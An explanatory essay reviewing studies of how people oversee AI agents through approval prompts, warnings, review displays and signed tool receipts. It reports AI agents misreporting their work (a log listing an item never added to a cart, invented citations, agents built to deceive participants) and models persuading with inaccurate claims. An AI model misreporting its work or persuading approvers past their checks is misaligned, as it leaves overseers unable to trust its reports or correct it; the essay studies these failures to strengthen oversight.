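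About 17% of testers refused the planted command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Planting several commands in each session would show whether the same person refuses fewer of them over time. Fatigue can't explain most of the approvals, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

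A better reason for caution is that the project was artificial. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a developer who lets an agent delete the wrong folder can lose a week's work. Some testers may have assumed that no command could do much harm in a test environment, or that the researchers wanted them to keep going. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

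Anthropic's interest in replacing most prompts is another reason for caution. The comparison also favors the check, because Anthropic designed it to block destructive and irreversible actions and the planted commands were clear examples of danger. The post also doesn't report how often the check or the testers refused safe commands in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

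With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The result is good evidence that people working through routine prompts with little at stake overlook a dangerous one.

### Players who expected threats

People do far better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. In data covering 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk.

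About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew it was a test. They caught about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 14% of commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Differences in the people and the commands must explain some of that gap. Many players probably came from Hacker News, a technology forum where the game attracted interest, so they may have known more about shell commands than the testers. Still, the gap is so wide that the testers' main problem was probably inattention rather than lack of knowledge.

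Wauters found that 35.2% of players in the game caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some players caught every threat by refusing nearly every command. A manager who did this with payments would block legitimate ones, such as those to the timber supplier, along with the fraudulent ones.

### Requests that go beyond the task

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people refuse actions that are harmless in general but that the user never asked for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterward. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass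 or reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

One group of 34 people decided whether to approve each action. They approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40%). The prompts described each action truthfully and in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Participants therefore had no source to check and only had to remember what they had asked for.

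Some approvals were not serious mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding those calls, the group approved 32% of the requests that went beyond the task. But participants in another group approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said before the simulation an assistant should never take.

The group that decided on everything took an average of 142 seconds to make 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. That is too little time to open a contract and find its payment clause.

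Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter. For 44 participants, a model handled eight of the necessary actions automatically and passed ten actions to each participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven on average. The simulation may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

The remaining 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task. Yan can't explain why this rate was so high, since these people saw only requests in categories they had chosen to decide case by case. All three groups reported feeling in control. None of the participants risked real money or data, so the approval rates probably overstate how freely people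 would spend their own money.

### Misleading agents and three warnings

The prompts in Yan's study were truthful. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the agent's output is misleading. Their 303 participants worked with agents set up to deceive them. Each person worked through three of nine scenarios, which included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and comparing transport prices. Participants had a realistic workspace with, for example, résumés, a working mailbox or a code repository, so in many cases they could have compared the agent's answer with its source.

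Each participant received one of three warnings: a static notice at the start, a small reminder beside every response, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious and made them acknowledge it before continuing.

Li and colleagues then asked whether participants had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the output, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. The rate was 8.6% with the static notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. Participants correctly described the problem less often, in 2.7% of cases with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert.

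The paper presents the noticing rates as shares of people, but 8.6% of the 183 people listed under the static notice is not a whole number. The rates fit as shares of tasks (47 of 549, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180). Of the 303 people, 85 (28%) noticed something, which is still low but more than three times the headline figure.

The group sizes are a more serious problem. The description of the method gives randomly assigned groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. These can't both be right, and an even random split would almost never produce groups as unequal as those in the results. If the largest group was formed in some other way, part of the apparent difference between the warnings may come from differences between the people in each group.

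The measure has its own weaknesses. Every scenario contained a deception, so there is no way to know how many people would have called an honest answer questionable. Participants may also have forgotten a passing doubt by the time they answered, or claimed one in hindsight. And because the alert appeared only when something was wrong, people could have reported a problem just because the alert told them there was one. Even so, they reported nothing in three quarters of the tasks with the alert.

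In one scenario that comes close to fabricated evidence, an agent that was supposed to search the web and cite its sources invented the citations. The share of people who noticed rose from 9.8% with the static notice to 50% with the alert. In the scenario about comparing transport prices, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since looking up a search result is easier than going through a travel itinerary. This is plausible and matches the order of difficulty for the manager's checks. But only about 20 people saw the alert in each scenario, so the comparison is between roughly 10 people who noticed and 3. The noticing rate also doesn't measure whether anyone opened a cited page.

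Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often or always double-check AI output. They noticed a problem in 8.3% of tasks, almost the same as the 8.2% for everyone else. Some participants who missed the deception trusted the agents more after seeing warnings. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

### Did experts do worse?

Li and colleagues also report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with advanced IT skills noticed less than other participants. With the static notice, the rates were 6.8% for experts (14 of 207 tasks) and 9.6% for others (33 of 342). If the two groups were equally observant, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. That estimate treats every task as independent, but each person did three, so the evidence is weaker still. Experts also noticed less under the other two warnings, but the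 gap is just as compatible with chance when all three are pooled.

The paradox looks stronger in the two coding scenarios, where experts noticed 0% and 9.1% of problems and others noticed 8.1% and 13.5%. The others' percentages correspond to 3 and 5 people out of 37. Li and colleagues also steered people with relevant backgrounds toward these scenarios, so the overall figures partly compare experts on one set of tasks with other people on another.

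*Looks Fine to Me* found the opposite when programmers reviewed an agent's code. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These groups were small too, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it makes sense that skill would help when the fault is in the reviewer's own field. Together, the two studies give no good reason to think an accountant would check an invoice worse than a novice would.

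### Checking a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use the evidence an agent provides. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. Magentic-UI shows screenshots of the pages it visited, along with its plan and a written list of its steps, and it asks for approval before irreversible actions.

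In the first study, participants asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two.

The log is a small example of unsupported evidence, since it gave the agent's account of its steps rather than the cart's contents. The participant could have caught the error by looking at the cart in the browser, but the finance manager has nothing comparable to look at to verify an account check.

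Participants also missed the agent's guesses. They asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and in six of the 12 runs the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Ten of the 12 runs ended with a wrong answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

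Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected that the written list of steps was too long to review, so in the second study they tried three shorter displays. Participants saw a finished answer and judged whether it was correct. They could still open the full list of steps.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order, with screenshots | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
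| Citation | A written explanation with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23. Each display had its own set of questions, so the specification may have done best partly because its questions were easier. People also spent longest on it, which might explain some of its advantage.

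When explaining why they accepted wrong answers, several participants said that the agent's process looked reasonable or resembled what they would have done. But a sensible plan can contain a badly executed step, and the flowchart emphasized the plan. Others trusted an answer because it came with evidence. One wrote of a display that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." An approver could likewise trust an agent that gives three neatly linked reasons, without following the links.

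The specification could also show what the agent had failed to find, which a list of supporting evidence can't. One participant ranked it first for this reason, and because the other two displays gave an impression of confidence that the agent's work did not justify. Showing what was not found helps somewhat against selective evidence, but only for things the agent had looked for.

### Faster and surer, but barely more accurate

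In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared Magentic-UI's ordinary display with one that linked the specification to the full list of steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

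| Outcome | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when a participant correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when a participant accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. Based on the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, the difference arose because participants rejected two fewer right answers with the new display. The new display also saved time, but in this sample it did not help participants catch more errors. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

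The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, because people who feel sure have less reason to keep checking. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly treated as met got a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. An approval prompt that turned an agent's claims into check marks would carry the same risk unless something other than the agent had verified the claims.

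The study had 12 participants, so its estimates of these effects are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero. The interval for the effect on participants' confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so that effect could be negligible or very large. Participants could also redo the agent's searches, and many did, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Participants were still aware of the limits of checking, and one described "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search" without being able to verify it.

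### When the tests pass and the code is wrong

Passing tests are probably the most common evidence that coding agents offer. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026), some developers treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how people respond when passing tests don't establish that code is correct. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of them, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden fault. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

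They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. The researchers traced where the others went wrong:

- In 65 attempts, the participant did some checking beyond the automatic checks.
- In 40, the extra checking concerned a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, it produced evidence that could have revealed the fault.
- In 30, the participant recognized the fault, and in 26 of those they fixed it. Two more faults came to light in other ways.

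The paper's conclusion that participants never produced the revealing evidence is too strong, because they did so in about half the attempts. In five attempts, however, they had the evidence but did not recognize what it meant.

One task shows why effort was not enough. The agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible test with a canceled charge would expose the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the code would not return the correct balance of zero. The finance manager could similarly waste time studying the timber contract when the problem is in the email.

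Participants who missed a fault were usually confident, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those attempts. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, and failed ones took 5.8. But participants who found a fault also spent time fixing it, so the extra minutes may partly be a result of success.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and the share of faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the gain, and approvers rarely get such prompt feedback.

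An obvious failure also seemed to make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people had a faultless task in between, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks.

### From noticing danger to checking evidence

The results from Anthropic, Wauters and Yan are about whether people notice danger. Participants had no contract to open or claim to check against a source, so the 13.6% figure does not estimate how often approvers would catch a false citation. That rate could well be lower, because the approver would have to do more than read the prompt. It could also be higher for a manager who is about to send $18,400 and handles a few payments a day instead of dozens of commands an hour.

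The review studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and in *Looks Fine to Me* do involve checking evidence, and the part of Li and colleagues' study with invented citations is similar. In the review studies, people caught roughly 40% to 65% of the errors with most displays. They had several minutes for each answer or task, and many knew they were supposed to judge whether the work was correct. Someone who spends eight seconds on an approval prompt would probably catch fewer errors.

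None of these experiments tested both parts of the manager's job, which are deciding whether to approve an action and checking the evidence for it. An experiment that did would need to show approvers pending actions with reasons and sources attached, some of them false, and record whether they opened the sources before deciding. It would also need to include payments that should go ahead, since an approver could block every payment backed by a false citation by refusing them all.

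## Experiments on automation bias and on persuasion by evidence

The experiments with approvers show that people miss faults, but provide less evidence about why they do. Psychologists began studying that question long before AI agents existed, and later researchers have studied it using mazes, photographs of meals and political arguments. In these studies, researchers could choose when the machine would be wrong and change one factor at a time, such as people's training or the effort needed to check.

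### An aid that is usually right

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. She published the experiment in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design.

The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The instructions said that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

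Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. An *omission error* is missing an event because the aid did not announce it. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary information. The finance manager would make an omission error by overlooking split timber that the agent didn't mention, and a commission error by paying into the new account on the agent's recommendation when the company's own records show a different one.

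Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without an aid. (The study's discussion implies 35% for the first group, but its averages give 41%.) Students with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions. Of the 39 in the analysis, nine followed all six and one followed none.

Students with the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. A company would be right to keep such an aid if every mistake cost the same, but a payment to an impersonator costs far more than a late payment.

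The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain their errors. They knew it was fallible and followed it anyway, so a warning in an approval prompt that the agent can make mistakes may not change approvers' behavior much.

A follow-up study tested whether people look at the other instruments and dismiss them, or never look at them. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. Each made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and was told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from -1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it.

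Skitka concluded that the simulator errors came from failing to look. Hypothetical choices with stated reliabilities are weak evidence about behavior in a cockpit, but they suggest that people can use contrary information once they are shown it. An approval prompt could therefore show the account the company last paid next to the account in the pending call.

### Training, a second person and experience

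A second simulator experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who all had the aid and worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions, and the training came in three versions.

| What the training said about the aid's instructions | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| You can check them | 64% |
| You must check them | 55% |
| People tend to rely on such aids too much and make two kinds of error, so check them | 43% |

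Only the third version made a statistically significant difference, and people who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the versions reduced omission errors. Skitka's claim that telling people they must check had no impact is too strong, because an experiment with 32 individuals or pairs in each training group could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Neither the "Verify" label nor adding a second student to the crew made a significant difference. The result for pairs matters to a company that requires two signatures on large payments. Like a second signer, the second student shared responsibility for monitoring but had other work to do, in this case 75 multiplication problems. Both students also watched the same screen with the same aid, so the second could not make an independent check. A second signer could make one by phoning the supplier.

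In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. They attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine handles well and more to those that need a person. In the simulator, the joystick needed constant attention, while the aid seemed to be monitoring the gauges already.

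On this account, experience alone doesn't help because a long run of good advice gives people less reason to check. Telling them to verify everything doesn't give them more time or attention to do it.

Approvers' experience can also fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation to AI agents. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. A manager who has approved an agent's payments for two years may no longer remember which suppliers give thirty days' credit. The 2026 paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and hour-long experiments can't test a decline over years.

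The students in the simulator could check accurate gauges at a glance on the same screen, whereas the finance manager reading an approval prompt has to open another program and may find no independent record. But the manager doesn't have to steer anything while reading the prompt, and can delay the payment.

### Faults that rarely appear

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a laboratory version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

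This suggests that some of the experiments with approvers overstate how well people would do when unsafe actions are rare. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, half of the agent's answers were wrong, and about a third of the commands in Wauters's game were threats. If one payment in fifty is unsafe, the manager's catch rate could be well below the rates in those experiments. Each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command among routine ones, and that rarity may also help explain why so few refused it.

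The analogy is limited because searching an image for a tool is different from checking an account number against a record. A manager who checks every time should notice even a rare mismatch. The greater danger is that the manager stops checking after hundreds of matches.

### Explanations that argue and explanations that can be checked

The three reasons in the finance manager's prompt are a kind of explanation, and designers have long hoped that explanations would help people notice when a machine is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, which made it about as accurate as an unaided person.

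Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For a review, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. For a logic question, it was a short written argument. The researchers prepared an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so when the AI chose a wrong answer, people read an argument written for that answer.

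The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with an explanation of the AI's choice and 89% of the time with the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

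Bansal and colleagues summarize this by saying that explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. On the book reviews, however, people did 5% better with an explanation when the AI was wrong, possibly because most readers could spot its mistakes themselves.

People also valued help that did not improve their decisions. On the logic questions, one version gave the argument for the AI's choice and, when the AI was unsure, an argument for its second choice too. Of the people who saw this version, 63% found the AI useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score. The two groups were about equally accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display made people more confident but barely more accurate.

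Explanations worked better in an experiment where they made the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and the path went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

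In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer of them. Solving a large maze is slow, but people can check a highlighted path much faster by following it and looking for a wall. When the explanation instead described the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which gave the same information but took much more work to use, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation.

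People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This agrees with the newer experiments on AI advice and with the rule for when a check is worth the effort.

The two sets of results are consistent. The arguments in the logic questions gave people a reason to agree, but people still had to solve the problem to check whether the argument was sound. When a path was highlighted in a large maze, they could check the answer without solving the maze, and they could see when it was wrong.

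Suppose reading the timber contract takes the manager six minutes, which costs $6 at $60 an hour. A prompt that opened the contract at the payment clause might cut this to 20 seconds, or 33 cents. If either check had an 80% chance of catching a $5,000 mistake, reading the whole contract would be worthwhile when the chance of a mistake was above 0.15%, and reading the clause when it was above about 0.008%. A summary of the clause in the agent's words would be even quicker to read, but as with the arguments in the logic questions, the manager couldn't tell whether it was true.

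The explanations in the maze task were easier to check than an agent's evidence in one important way, because Vasconcelos and colleagues designed every wrong explanation so that a wall in the maze revealed the error. The evidence for a faulty payment may contain no such visible sign.

In one version of the maze, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice when they can see it is wrong, but whoever colors the path must already have found the mistake.

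### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people don't examine an explanation on their own, a designer can try to make them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an experiment that asked 199 people to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographed meals and choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized in a photograph and suggested replacements, with figures for flavor and carbohydrates. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognize the ingredient that mattered most and suggested replacing another one. In those cases its list was like selective evidence, except that anyone could see the missing ingredient in the photograph.

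Some people saw the advice immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, in which they had to click a button to see the advice, choose an answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
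| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

People who worked alone found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, while those who saw its advice immediately almost never did. The three designs that made people think recovered less than half of that loss and did not differ significantly from one another. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so a company that measured only overall accuracy would miss the benefit.

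The designs that made people think reduced user satisfaction only slightly in this experiment, although Buçinca and colleagues emphasize the reduction. On a five-point scale, people rated these designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also liked them slightly less (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91), but chance could explain both of those differences. Across the whole experiment, people who gave higher ratings for liking and trust did worse when the AI was wrong.

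The benefit may also depend on the person. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both the ingredient and the best replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among those who said they enjoy hard thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the others. The smaller increase could be due to chance. But both groups became much better at identifying the ingredient.

A session of about 15 minutes is weak evidence of whether people would put up with such a design at work. A 30-second wait on each of forty invoices would add 20 minutes to the manager's week, and many users of coding agents already switch off prompts that take a second to answer. The manager would also have to do part of the agent's work in order to decide first. None of these experiments tested a lighter version, which might show only the payee, amount and account, ask whether the manager expected the payment, and then show the agent's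 reasons.

### Persuasion by the number of claims

An approver who reads the agent's reasons can still be misled by them. The mathematical models of persuasion assume that the listener reasons correctly from the evidence, but experiments with chatbots measure what changes people's minds.

The largest study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

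Asking a model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values moved opinions less than that instruction did. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The researchers also counted claims that a fact-checker could test. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the facts strategy, and fewer than ten with the other strategies. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight strategies, its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

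Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Part of the persuasion may therefore have come from false claims that people had no time to check. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so 25 claims would leave about 20 seconds for each. Similarly, an agent that attached 25 facts to a payment would look thorough but make a full check take much longer.

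A model can also learn this style without being told to use it. In one experiment, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This made a group of open models 2.3 points more persuasive, and they also made about one more factual claim per conversation. Training an agent on which justifications won approval might have a similar result. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related loop, in which poor oversight of a system feeds back into its training. Neither work tests this with approval decisions.

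Later experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

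The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The test changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Limiting justifications to a short length might therefore make an agent less persuasive, but the justifications would also leave out more information. It would be better to limit only the length of the agent's own argument and keep the full sources one click away.

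### From political opinions to permission

A ten-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that approvers would allow ten more actions in every hundred. Political questions often have no correct answer, and participants face no consequences for changing their minds. The donation experiment is closer to approval because people gave up real money. But a donor can give or refuse for any reason, whereas a finance manager may have a duty to refuse.

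That duty could protect against persuasion. If company rules require a second signature for amounts above $15,000, one signature isn't enough, whatever the agent argues. But the manager has to remember the rule while reading three good reasons to go ahead, and the simulator experiments suggest that people easily neglect a duty to check. None of the persuasion experiments gave participants a rule to enforce.

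Users of Claude Code also approve nearly all permission prompts already, so a justification can change the outcome only in the few cases where they would otherwise refuse. The closest equivalent in the political experiments is a participant who starts out opposed. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of these participants ended up supporting the position after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of human persuaders.

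An approver who has doubts may ask the agent whether it is sure, which turns a fixed prompt into a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Those models were instructed to persuade, and an agent without that instruction might admit its mistake when asked. But the approver can't rely on that, so it is safer to check with the supplier or in the company's own records.

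Evidence can also persuade because it is good. A manager who was about to refuse the timber payment is right to approve it after seeing a genuine contract and a signed delivery note. How much a justification persuades people therefore doesn't show whether it does harm. To find that out, researchers have to compare its effect on decisions about actions that should go ahead with its effect on decisions about actions that should not.

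Suppose that 20 of 1,000 payments are unsafe, and that without any justification a manager would approve 90% of the safe ones and 40% of the unsafe ones. One style of justification raises these rates to 98% and 44%, so the manager approves about 78 more safe payments and about one more unsafe one. Another style raises them to 98% and 90%, so the manager approves the same 78 additional safe payments but ten more unsafe ones. Both styles are persuasive, and the manager would see no difference between them on the 980 safe payments.

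## Records that make an agent's evidence checkable

If an agent writes good and bad justifications equally well, the manager can't tell them apart by reading them and has to compare them with records the agent didn't write. Standards for such records already exist for data, software and bank payments, and researchers are now adapting the same ideas to agents.

### A log the agent can't write

The runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, can act as the trusted recorder. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a runtime that writes a receipt for every call. For the account check, the receipt would contain the tool's name, the time, a few facts from the answer, and separate digital fingerprints of the request and the full answer.

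The runtime then signs the receipt by combining its contents with a secret key to calculate a code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, which the model never sees. If the model writes "account check succeeded" without having run a check, no receipt exists and the model can't forge one. If somebody later edits the time on a real receipt, the code no longer matches the contents.

The signature formula in Basu's paper covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two fingerprints and the time, although Basu says that editing the number of results would also break the signature. Software that relied on the number of results or the extracted facts would have to recalculate them from the stored answer.

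Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated replies, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Each reply took less than 15 milliseconds to check. Real errors may be harder to match to a receipt than planted ones. The system prompts the model to tag each claim with its receipt, but 8% to 15% of replies, depending on the model, came without tags, and the system treats those as having no evidence.

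In Basu's design, the same key both signs and checks receipts, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a similar design, uses a private key for signing and a public one for checking, so an outside auditor could verify the log without being able to rewrite it. The design also distinguishes a call that the software rejected before running it from one that ran and failed. Before the user sees a reply, software compares any claim to have changed something with the receipts from that turn, so "I have paid the supplier" needs a receipt for a successful payment.

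Software companies have a similar problem with claims about how they built a program. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, grades the records that support such claims. At the first level in SLSA's Build track, a record exists but is trivial to forge. At the second, a hosted platform creates and signs the record. At the third, the platform also keeps the signing key away from the build steps that its users write.

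An agent's own account of its work is at best a first-level record. Signed receipts are closer to the third level, but only if the agent has no access to the signing key. A recorder that runs on the same computer and under the same user account as a coding agent may not keep the key from the agent.

The manager still has to trust whoever runs the recorder. SLSA treats this as unavoidable and recommends trusting a small number of platforms, which experts can examine closely. Most agent logs currently offer less assurance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do. The descriptions of the tracing systems it compares don't mention signatures or any other protection against later editing. A log without such protection is only as trustworthy as the party that holds it, which may be the company that sells the agent.

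Test results can have signed records too. The in-toto Attestation Framework sets a format for verifiable claims about any aspect of how software is produced. Its test-result record, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev, has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. If a coding agent passed only one test in five, an approver with this record would also see the other four. But the record covers a single run, so the approver would also need the records of earlier runs. It also can't list a test that nobody wrote, such as the test of a charge and an equal refund that would have exposed the fault in *Looks Fine to Me*.

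### The same document and the same words

A log can show that the agent opened the timber contract, but the manager also needs to know that the contract on the screen is the one the agent read. A *content hash* is a fingerprint that software calculates from every byte of a file. Changing a single comma changes the hash, and in practice two different files never share one. If the recorder stores the hash when the agent opens the contract, the manager's software can later calculate the hash of the contract on the screen and check that the two match.

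If the hashes match, the file hasn't changed. A mismatch doesn't prove that the wording changed, because saving a document again can alter its hidden data. The hash also can't show whether somebody has a renewed contract with different terms in their inbox.

The next step is to match the agent's quotation to a passage in that file. *TRACER* (2026) requires an agent to support each sentence with text copied character for character from a tool's output. Software can check the copy without understanding the text. The agent also has to label how the sentence relates to the text, for example as a quotation, a summary or an inference. The labels could help the manager decide where to spend time, since an inference from a contract needs more thought than a quotation. But the agent chooses the label, so the label also needs to be checked.

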